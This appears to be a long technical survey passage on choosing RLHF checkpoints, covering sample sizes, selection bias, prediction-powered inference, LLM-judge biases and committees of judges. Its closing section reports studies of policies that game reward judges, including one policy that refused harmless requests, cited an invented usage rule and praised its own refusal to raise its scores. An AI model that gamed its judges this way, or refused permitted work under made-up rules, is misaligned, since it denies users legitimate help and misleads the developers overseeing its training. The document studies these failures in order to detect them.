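The weakness of staging is that later evaluators never see the candidates that earlier ones rejected. A developer can check whether good candidates were lost by adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the strong judge's list. If some of them beat the shortlisted candidates, the reward model rejected too many.

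A frontier model may not be necessary for the whole middle stage. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measured the cost of using an LLM judge to find the top few of many candidates. Up to a point, a cheap judge with a statistical correction for its bias reached a given recall (the share of the true top candidates found) for less money than a frontier judge. The frontier judge was worth its price for the last few points of recall, and it reached perfect recall for about $0.42. The paper notes that API prices change too often for the exact cost ratio to hold.

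### How Meta selected Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, describes an early version of this procedure. Meta trained the chat model in five rounds of RLHF. In each round, the researchers saved money and time by comparing several variants on how much they improved the score from the latest reward models. People evaluated only the major versions.

The researchers first tested whether the reward score was suitable for this role. Three annotators rated answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores generally rose with the human ratings. To guard against overoptimization, the researchers also tracked a second, more general reward model that they had trained on a variety of open-source preference datasets. They saw no divergence between the two sets of scores, and suggest that regularly updating the reward models may have prevented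 it. That is plausible, since fresh labels counter drift, but the scores may also have agreed because the models shared a bias.

The KL penalty was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Every model trained for 200 to 400 PPO updates, and the researchers used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Each update of the largest model took about 330 seconds, so 400 updates took about 37 hours. The researchers also used answers from both the new and the previous model in the next round of human labelling, which let them compare the two on new prompts without extra labelling.

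Llama 2's measured lead over ChatGPT depended on the evaluator. Meta's own reward models gave it a larger lead than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 still gave the latest version more than 60% of the wins. In the human evaluation, which used about 4,000 prompts with three raters each, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, for a win rate of 52.6% excluding ties. The prompts differed, so the gap between 60% and 52.6% isn't purely a difference between judges, but the lead shrank each time Meta moved to an evaluator further from the training. The raters also agreed least when the two models were about equally good, as is usually the case when people compare finalists.

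### What later reports disclose

Few papers since then explain how their authors chose a checkpoint. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, notes that most papers in that field don't state their selection rule.

The developers of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot used a 19-item "canary" benchmark, small enough to run on many closely spaced checkpoints (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026). In the two runs that produced shipped models, every checkpoint passed at least 14 items. The developers shipped the highest-scoring checkpoint from each run, at steps 690 and 590.

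A 19-item test can distinguish a working checkpoint from a broken one, but it is too small to reliably detect slight differences between good checkpoints. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each item independently, it would pass all 19 about one time in seven and 15 or fewer about one time in nine. Much of the variation between neighbouring checkpoints could therefore be luck. But each run had a stretch of consecutive checkpoints that all scored 18 or 19, which is less likely to be luck, so a checkpoint inside such a stretch is a safer choice than an isolated peak.

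*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used more evaluators, from cheapest to most expensive. After automatic benchmarks, four language-model judges compared the trained policy with the original, and then human annotators did the same. The majority of the judges favoured the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%, compared with 50.7% and 8.7% for the human majority. The humans left far more comparisons undecided, but the trained policy won 83% of the decided ones with the judges and 85% with the humans. The annotators were not experts and the test was small, so the researchers treat it as a rough check.

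### How many comparisons a decision takes

Suppose version A truly beats version B on a share p of prompts, leaving out ties. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with only a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of comparisons required is about

n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The factor 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For p = 0.55, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring that gives about 780.

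| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and ties increase it further. If 40% of comparisons end without a winner, as in the human test just described, getting 780 decisive comparisons takes 1,300 prompts.

Random errors by the judge increase the number of comparisons needed. If 20% of its verdicts are wrong, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 2,200 comparisons. This is affordable with a language model as the judge.

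*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) shows how large a difference a typical test can detect. The researchers had evaluated their new training method, TEA, mainly with reward models, so they added an independent judge, DeepSeek-v4 Pro. For each comparison, the reward model picked the best of 128 answers from each policy, and the judge chose between the two picks. TEA beat standard GRPO by 152 to 98 (60.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 67%) and a second baseline by 136 to 114 (54.4%, with an interval of 48% to 61%). The first result is solid, but two equally good methods would produce a margin as large as the second about one time in six.

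With 250 comparisons, a developer has only about a 35% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. The judge favoured TEA in every group of comparisons the paper reports, which is better evidence than the second result alone.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The calculation above is for two versions the developer picked in advance. Choosing the best of many versions introduces another error, because the top score is likely to be too high by chance.

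With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Suppose 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline, so each has a true win rate of 50%. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the winner will on average score

50 + 1.87 × 1.6 = 53%.

A developer who reports this figure claims a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. The average overstatement is 1.9 points with five candidates and 4.0 with 100.

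The overstatement is usually smaller for checkpoints from one run, because they answer the same prompts and often succeed or fail on the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls from three points to 2.1.

The remedy is to test the winner again on prompts that were not used to choose it. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), for example, compared the starting policy and five later checkpoints on 150 items, settled on the checkpoint at step 100, and only then measured it on 945 other items.

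New prompts remove the luck but not the judge's bias. Suppose a judge overrates some of the 20 candidates and underrates others, with biases that also have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The top score would then overstate the winner's quality by about three points even with unlimited prompts, and the error would recur if the same judge scored a new set. Scores from a different judge would reveal it if the two judges don't share the bias. The final figure should therefore come from new prompts and preferably a new judge.

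Selection can also distort comparisons between training methods. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* recalculates its results for 24 training configurations under three rules for choosing checkpoints. Reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed training length raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. Some of that gain is a real benefit of stopping at the right time. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark added another 0.52 points, which a developer who can release only one model would not get. The main results held under all three rules, but several differences of less than a point changed direction.

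### A test of small validation sets

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a limited validation set helps in choosing a checkpoint. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so no reward model was involved. Their main analysis covers 60 runs on maths problems, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. For each run, they chose checkpoints using validation sets of different sizes, then measured the chosen checkpoints' accuracy on separate test questions.

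The study compared three ways to choose a checkpoint. The usual method picks the one that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers (the lowest validation loss). The second picks the one that answers the most validation questions correctly. The third picks the one whose answers most often match the most common answer across all checkpoints, so it needs no answer key.

| Way of choosing | Gain from 32 to about 310 examples | Gain over the lowest loss | Gain over the last checkpoint |
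|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.32 | +0.71 | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Most agreement | +0.29 | +0.85 | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Lowest loss | +0.05 | n/a | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

The figures are percentage points of test accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets, and the last two columns use the full validation sets. More validation data helped, and checking the answers worked better than checking the loss, but neither of the better methods clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, increasing the validation set from 32 to 1,024 questions raised the first method's result by 0.87 points, but its lead over the last checkpoint was only 0.09 points (−0.06 to +0.22).

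Chang and colleagues also measured how much of a winning score was due to luck. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was due to selection.

These results don't justify keeping the last checkpoint in RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model no judge to exploit, so its late checkpoints rarely drop by the 16 to 22 points that Yang and colleagues saw in science. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a drop that large. The fine-tuning results are a better guide when several neighbouring checkpoints are nearly equal, which is common, and the developer gains little from a finer comparison.

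Checkpoint choices are equally unstable in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Nguyen and colleagues also tried choosing by average reward on held-out questions, where the reward depended on known solutions. In one setting, this method picked the best checkpoint, or one tied for best, in 4 of 12 comparisons, while keeping the last checkpoint did so in 2 of 12. In another setting, choosing by average reward never picked a best or tied-best checkpoint.

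### Correcting many cheap scores with a few trusted ones

Staged selection uses the judge's scores only to build a shortlist. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions, such as the judge's scores, in one estimate. Its confidence intervals are valid even if the predictions are biased.

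Suppose a developer wants to know how much better version A is than version B on a ten-point scale. Experts grade both versions' answers to 300 prompts and put A ahead by 0.10 on average. A language-model judge grades the same answers and puts A ahead by 0.28. The judge also grades answers to 5,000 other prompts, where A leads by 0.34. The estimate is

experts' lead + λ · (judge's lead on the 5,000 − judge's lead on the 300)

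= 0.10 + λ · (0.34 − 0.28).

This λ sets the weight between the two kinds of evidence and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.16. The judge's bias toward A cancels out. An extra half point for A on every prompt would raise both of the judge's averages by 0.5 and leave the estimate at 0.16. We learn from the judge's 5,000 scores only that the experts' 300 prompts happened to suit A a little less than prompts usually do.

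The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation across prompts between the judge's score differences and the experts'. With the best λ and unlimited judge scores, n expert labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels would give without the judge.

| Correlation | 300 trusted labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 590 |
| 0.9 | 1,580 |

With 5,000 cheap scores instead of an unlimited number, the 590 becomes about 560, so buying more of them soon stops helping.

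The original method fixes the judge's weight, λ, at 1, which can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge. If the judge's score differences vary as much as the experts' but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them, the variance is 40% higher than with the expert labels alone, so 300 labels give the precision of about 214. *PPI++* (2023) estimates the best λ from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the expert labels.

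Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to comparing machine translation systems. They used six datasets with existing human scores, each containing 1,098 to 1,955 source texts. In each of 1,000 trials per setting, they revealed 20 to 200 of the human scores, gave the method automatic scores for 800 more texts, and checked the result against the full set of human scores.

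Nominal 95% intervals based only on GEMBA, a language-model judge, were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

The study also supports having both versions answer the same prompts. Using separate prompts for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With few trusted labels, the standard test can produce too many false positives. The researchers suggest a safer alternative, a permutation test that randomly reverses the signs of the differences. They tested only translation and ignored disagreement between human raters.

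### The limit on what a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how badly even an accurate judge can misrank models. If a judge agrees with the true verdict on 90% of answers, its errors could raise one model's score by ten points and lower another's by ten. Unless we know more about the errors, only a true difference of more than 20 points guarantees the right order.

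Their main theorem limits how many trusted labels any correction can save. It applies when each answer simply passes or fails, and the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. For example, suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge grades 75% of the model's answers correctly. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the correction can at most double the effective number of trusted labels, however many verdicts the developer buys. No other unbiased method that uses the same random samples can do better.

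The condition describes evaluation at the frontier, where a new model may be better than any available judge. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit on savings is higher, reaching a factor of four when the judge makes half as many. Tasks where checking is much easier than answering can therefore allow larger savings. Choosing which prompts to label by category may also help a little, but in the researchers' tests the savings rarely exceeded a factor of two at the frontier.

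In practice the savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the savings factor stayed below two for pass-or-fail verdicts, except when the strongest judges graded a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some models but never reached it.

The theorem rarely applies directly to two similar checkpoints. If A's true win rate against B is 55%, the condition holds only for a judge that agrees with experts 50% to 55% of the time, and most judges do better. The formula with ρ still applies. When wins are split about evenly and the judge errs equally in both directions, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 85% gives a ρ of 0.7 and nearly doubles the value of the labels, while agreement of 75% adds only a third. Athene-RM-70B, the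 most accurate reward model in Frick and colleagues' test, agreed with 66.6% of human votes, which would add about 12%.

These savings shrink as training goes on. The correlation falls when the policy learns to write answers that the judge misgrades, and the judge's error varies between checkpoints. Suppose a judge overrates an early checkpoint by 5 points and a late one by 15. Subtracting 5 from both leaves the late one 10 points too high, so each finalist needs its own trusted labels. In the worst case, the judge's scores provide no information about quality. By the end of Wang's run with the 1B OLMo judge, the judge accepted every answer, so adding its scores to 300 trusted labels would give no more precision than using the 300 labels alone.

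## How to choose a strong judge or a committee of judges

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the training judge misses. It has to grade the answers being compared more accurately than the training judge does and make its own errors on different answers, and being more capable in general doesn't guarantee either.

Suppose the training judge wrongly passes 200 of a late checkpoint's 1,000 answers. Judge P grades 90% of the 1,000 correctly, but its 100 errors are all among those 200, so it catches only 100 of the training judge's mistakes. Judge Q grades only 85% correctly, but its 150 errors are spread evenly, so about 30 are among the 200 and it catches about 170 of the mistakes. Q's other errors add noise, but if they are equally common at every checkpoint, a larger set of prompts averages them out.

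### Why a more capable model may not judge better

Tan and colleagues built the JudgeBench benchmark from questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a correct GPT-4o answer to each question with a wrong one. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On the 350 pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did barely better than guessing. The test is harder on GPT-4o than on other models because it uses only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. But a developer creates the same situation by having a model grade answers to problems at the limit of its ability.

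More capable models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. The simplest version of their measure starts from the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would coincide on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually coincide on 91%, their similarity is

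(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, and question difficulty explained little of this. The tests were multiple-choice, so the trend could differ for long answers.

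Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar overlap in errors among recent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their lead in accuracy over five small open models depended on the task. They averaged 92% on these pairs, compared with 66% for the small models, but only 71% compared with 65% on 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

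### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested how much a ranking depends on the choice of judge. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before requesting any verdicts. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of answers from nine systems, then had five judges repeat every comparison in both orders. They predicted a median tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the voters', but it was 0.667 (95% interval 0.556 to 0.722).

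| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Misordered pairs, of 36 | Clear winners that match the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.778 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

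Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the voters on single comparisons, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The last column covers the 23 pairs of systems for which the votes showed a statistically clear winner. It gives the number of those pairs for which the judge also found a clear winner, and how often that winner matched the voters' choice.

The two cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, matched the votes more closely than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. The majority verdict of all five judges did no better than the best single judges.

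The weaker judges had consistent preferences that collecting more verdicts can't remove. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' winner for 22 of the 23 pairs. At every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to do so for 6 pairs, Opus for 8 and Luna for 16. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Opus scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 higher on average than the voters did, and Luna, an OpenAI model, scored them 0.25 higher. Opus ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. But Haiku, which is also an Anthropic model, scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 lower than the voters did, so you can't infer the direction of a judge's bias from its provider.

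A developer without human votes might repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. This helped filter out Luna's mistakes. When Haiku and Luna picked the same clear winner, that choice matched the votes in seven of eight cases, compared with seven of 14 for Luna alone. But requiring the two judges to agree left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and made the same single mistake, so comparing their verdicts did not reveal it. Without the votes, the developer could not have known which judge to distrust.

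The study is small, with one prompt and only one judge each from OpenAI and Google. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Without Luna, the median tau is 0.778, still below the predicted 0.8. The researchers had planned to use six judges but dropped one for logistical reasons after seeing part of the results.

### Whether votes are the right standard

The votes record which answer a user liked, and the user may not have known which was correct. The researchers suggest the larger judges might give correctness more weight than casual voters, but they didn't test this. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. Voters may not follow this order on hard questions.

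Single votes are also noisy. On comparisons where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A bias shared by the judges could explain the difference, but so could voters sometimes choosing the worse answer. *Swapping the Judge* describes an analysis by the Arena team in which the voter agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time, even when all twelve judges chose the same answer. Either explanation could account for that result too.

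The standard for choosing a judge should depend on what the policy is for. Agreement with casual votes is a reasonable standard for a chatbot that has to please its users, but for medical advice or code, the developer needs labels that record correctness. A judge that closely matches casual votes may also be a poor check on a reward model trained on them, because both may reward the same appealing mistakes.

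### Position and length

Many judges change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this on 25% of pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Close comparisons are the hardest, and judges were about three times as inconsistent when one model had written all the answers as when models of very different ability had written them. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs. Answers from neighbouring checkpoints are probably at least as hard to compare.

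Suppose two checkpoints are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If checkpoint A always comes first, it appears to win 60% of comparisons. The usual control is to run each comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the advantage but doubles the number of calls and produces fewer decisive results. Feng and colleagues also had judges write their own criteria for each question before comparing answers, which reduced the inconsistency between orders by 16%.

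Consistency alone doesn't make a judge accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order.

A developer can control for length by estimating its effect on the verdicts and subtracting it. Suppose checkpoint B wins 60% of comparisons with A, and its answers are 200 words longer on average. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), a 60% win rate is 0.41. If a regression across prompts shows that each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to B's log-odds, length accounts for 0.6. The remaining −0.19 corresponds to a win rate of about 45%, so A would be ahead if the answers were equally long. This correction can go too far, because some of the preference for length is legitimate. A developer should report both win rates and, if they imply different winners, read some of the answers.

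### Preference for related models

A judge can favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better each copy does when its own parent is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's copy wins 60% of contests when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, and the copy's win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. If Gemini's copy has the same relative advantage when Gemini judges, the leakage score for the pair is 20%.

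With Mistral 7B as the small model, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6%. The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
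| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The effect didn't appear in every pair, since GPT-4o and Llama scored about zero. It was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the large models only chose between answers and the copies were then trained on those choices with DPO, a setup closer to RLHF. The score has no human reference, so it doesn't show which of two disagreeing judges is right.

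The judges could not reliably recognize their own copies' answers, but a simple classifier told the three copies apart 82% of the time. Style seems to be an important clue. In a later test, rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. On a separate set with human labels, changing the instructions did not reduce a GPT-4 judge's bias toward related models, but a correction estimated on held-out examples reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

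This problem can arise even when models share no training history. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Every judge passed more answers from models whose errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models also resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the smaller Qwen was right on 41% of questions and Llama on 51%. A likely reason is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

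As with reward models that favour their own family, this bias matters most when the candidates started from different base models or were trained on different models' answers. The developer should therefore list the models that wrote the training answers or supplied the preferences, then choose a judge from a different family if possible.

### The comparison model

Telling two versions apart takes many more prompts if the fixed opponent (anchor) is much too strong. Suppose the versions have Bradley-Terry strengths of 0 and 0.2. They win 50% and 55% of the time against an opponent of strength 0, but 4.7% and 5.7% against one of strength 3. The random error is smaller against the stronger opponent, but the gap shrinks even more, so separating the versions takes about five times as many prompts. A checkpoint from the middle of the run is a good opponent for other checkpoints. When only two finalists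 are left, the judge should compare them directly.

### What a committee adds

A committee can average out errors that differ between its members. If all m judges have errors of the same size and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m times that of one judge. The committee is therefore as precise as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

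| Correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Measured correlations are often near those in the lower rows of the table. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on sentence-reasoning tasks with 100 human labels per item, and on pairs of chatbot answers. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. On the chatbot answers, the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

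This is less encouraging than the finding that made panels popular. Kohli credits the idea of using a panel to Verga and colleagues, who reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) that several small, diverse models did better than one large judge on six datasets.

Unequal accuracy among the judges further reduces the benefit of a committee. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority vote is right only 87% of the time, which is worse than using the best judge alone.

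A committee is more useful when the developer doesn't know which judge is best. In *Swapping the Judge*, a judge picked at random would have misordered 6.2 of the 36 pairs on average, while the majority vote misordered four. A labelled sample would have let the developer choose Haiku or Flash-Lite, each of which misordered two.

Mixing strong and weak judges increases independence but sacrifices some accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the three frontier judges named above, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between frontier judges and small open ones was 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the committee's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%.

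A low correlation doesn't prove that a committee is reliable either. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges with a strong position bias failed together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the committee look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable.

### Combining the verdicts

Majority voting is a sensible default. Hossain and colleagues tested two more complex methods for finding the most trustworthy verdicts, and neither beat majority voting on any of eight factuality datasets.

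Requiring a unanimous vote gives fewer but more reliable verdicts. Suppose each of three judges passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three pass 73% of good answers and only 2.7% of bad ones. If they all pass the same bad answers, they still pass 30% of them. In one dataset, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Counting only unanimous verdicts also removes many difficult prompts, which may be the ones on which two good checkpoints differ.

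Averaging scores keeps information about the size of each preference. If two judges put A ahead by 0.2 points and a third puts B ahead by 0.9, a majority vote picks A, but the average picks B. The average is better if the third judge found a dangerous error, and worse if that judge is biased. The developer should convert each judge's scores to a common scale before averaging, or the judge with the widest range will dominate the result.

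Weighted methods try to give better judges more influence. One judge-aware version of the Bradley-Terry model adds a factor g for each judge:

P(judge prefers A to B) = sigmoid(g · (r(A) − r(B))).

When answer A is one point stronger than answer B, a judge with g = 2 prefers A 88% of the time and a judge with g = 0.5 prefers it only 62% of the time, so the model gives the first judge more weight. Without trusted labels, however, the weights depend on how well the judges agree with one another. If three of four judges overrate long answers, they will keep agreeing, and the model will give the fourth little weight even though it is the only one that is right.

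Kohli tried an older method of this kind, Dawid-Skene, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of verdicts. It was less accurate than a plain majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled examples gained at most 0.2 points. *LLMs Judging LLMs* instead treats the judges' error rates as uncertain and checks whether the ranking holds under different assumptions about them. It held on some benchmarks but not on Omni-MATH, a set of maths problems.

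Whichever rule the developer uses, each prompt counts as one independent test of the two systems, however many judges grade it. Ten judges who grade 100 prompts produce 1,000 votes but only 100 independent tests. In some of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted prompts.

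### Testing a judge before use

A developer can't safely choose a judge or a committee from a leaderboard, and so needs trusted labels for a sample of answers from the candidate versions. The sample should include early and late checkpoints and several settings. An answer key can supply the labels for tasks with checkable solutions. For other tasks, qualified people have to grade the answers without seeing which version wrote them or what the judges decided.

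Accuracy is the first thing to measure. With 100 labels, an observed accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%. With 400 labels, the interval narrows to about 76% to 84%. A hundred labels can be enough to detect an inaccurate judge like Luna, but not to tell which of two good judges is better.

Next, the developer should check whether the judge's errors favour one checkpoint over another. Suppose experts reject 100 answers from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one, and the judge passes 25 of the first group and 45 of the second. The difference is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 33, so the judge very probably passes bad answers from the late checkpoint more often, even if the judge's overall accuracy looks acceptable.

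The same labels show how much the strong judge's errors overlap with the training judge's. Suppose the training judge is wrong on 20% of answers and the strong judge on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of answers. If both are in fact wrong on 8%, the strong judge misses 40% of the training judge's mistakes. The labeled sample needs to include answers where the two judges agree as well as answers where they disagree, because shared mistakes occur only where they agree.

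A judge that passes this test can fail it later if the policy's answers change. Judges fine-tuned for grading are a particular concern because they learned from older models' answers, and Tan and colleagues note that such judges often do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The developer should label a fresh sample whenever the policy, the task or the judge changes.

Commercial judges can also become unavailable, which forced Li and colleagues to replace Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment. A developer who has to switch judges must validate the new one and use it to grade the old checkpoints again, which requires keeping the checkpoints, or at least their answers.

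## When the trained model also fools the strong judge

A policy can learn to fool a strong judge that never supplied any of its reward if it exploits an error that the training judge and the strong judge share. Both judges' scores then rise while the answers get no better, so a developer who compares the two curves sees nothing wrong.

Shared errors have two main sources. A developer may have built the training judge by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, so that it also learned the larger model's mistakes. Unrelated judges can also make the same mistakes, because a wrong answer that convinces one model tends to convince others.

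### Rising scores without answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores to serve as training judges. Some of these judges gave only a score. Others reasoned in writing first, and the researchers trained them to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores.

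They then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. With the score-only judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score from the training judge, while their reference scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who followed the two-curve procedure would have kept a checkpoint from the end of the run.

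Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that the policy was refusing harmless requests, citing a usage rule it had invented, and adding text that praised the refusal. The reference judge's instructions already warned against manipulative outputs. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

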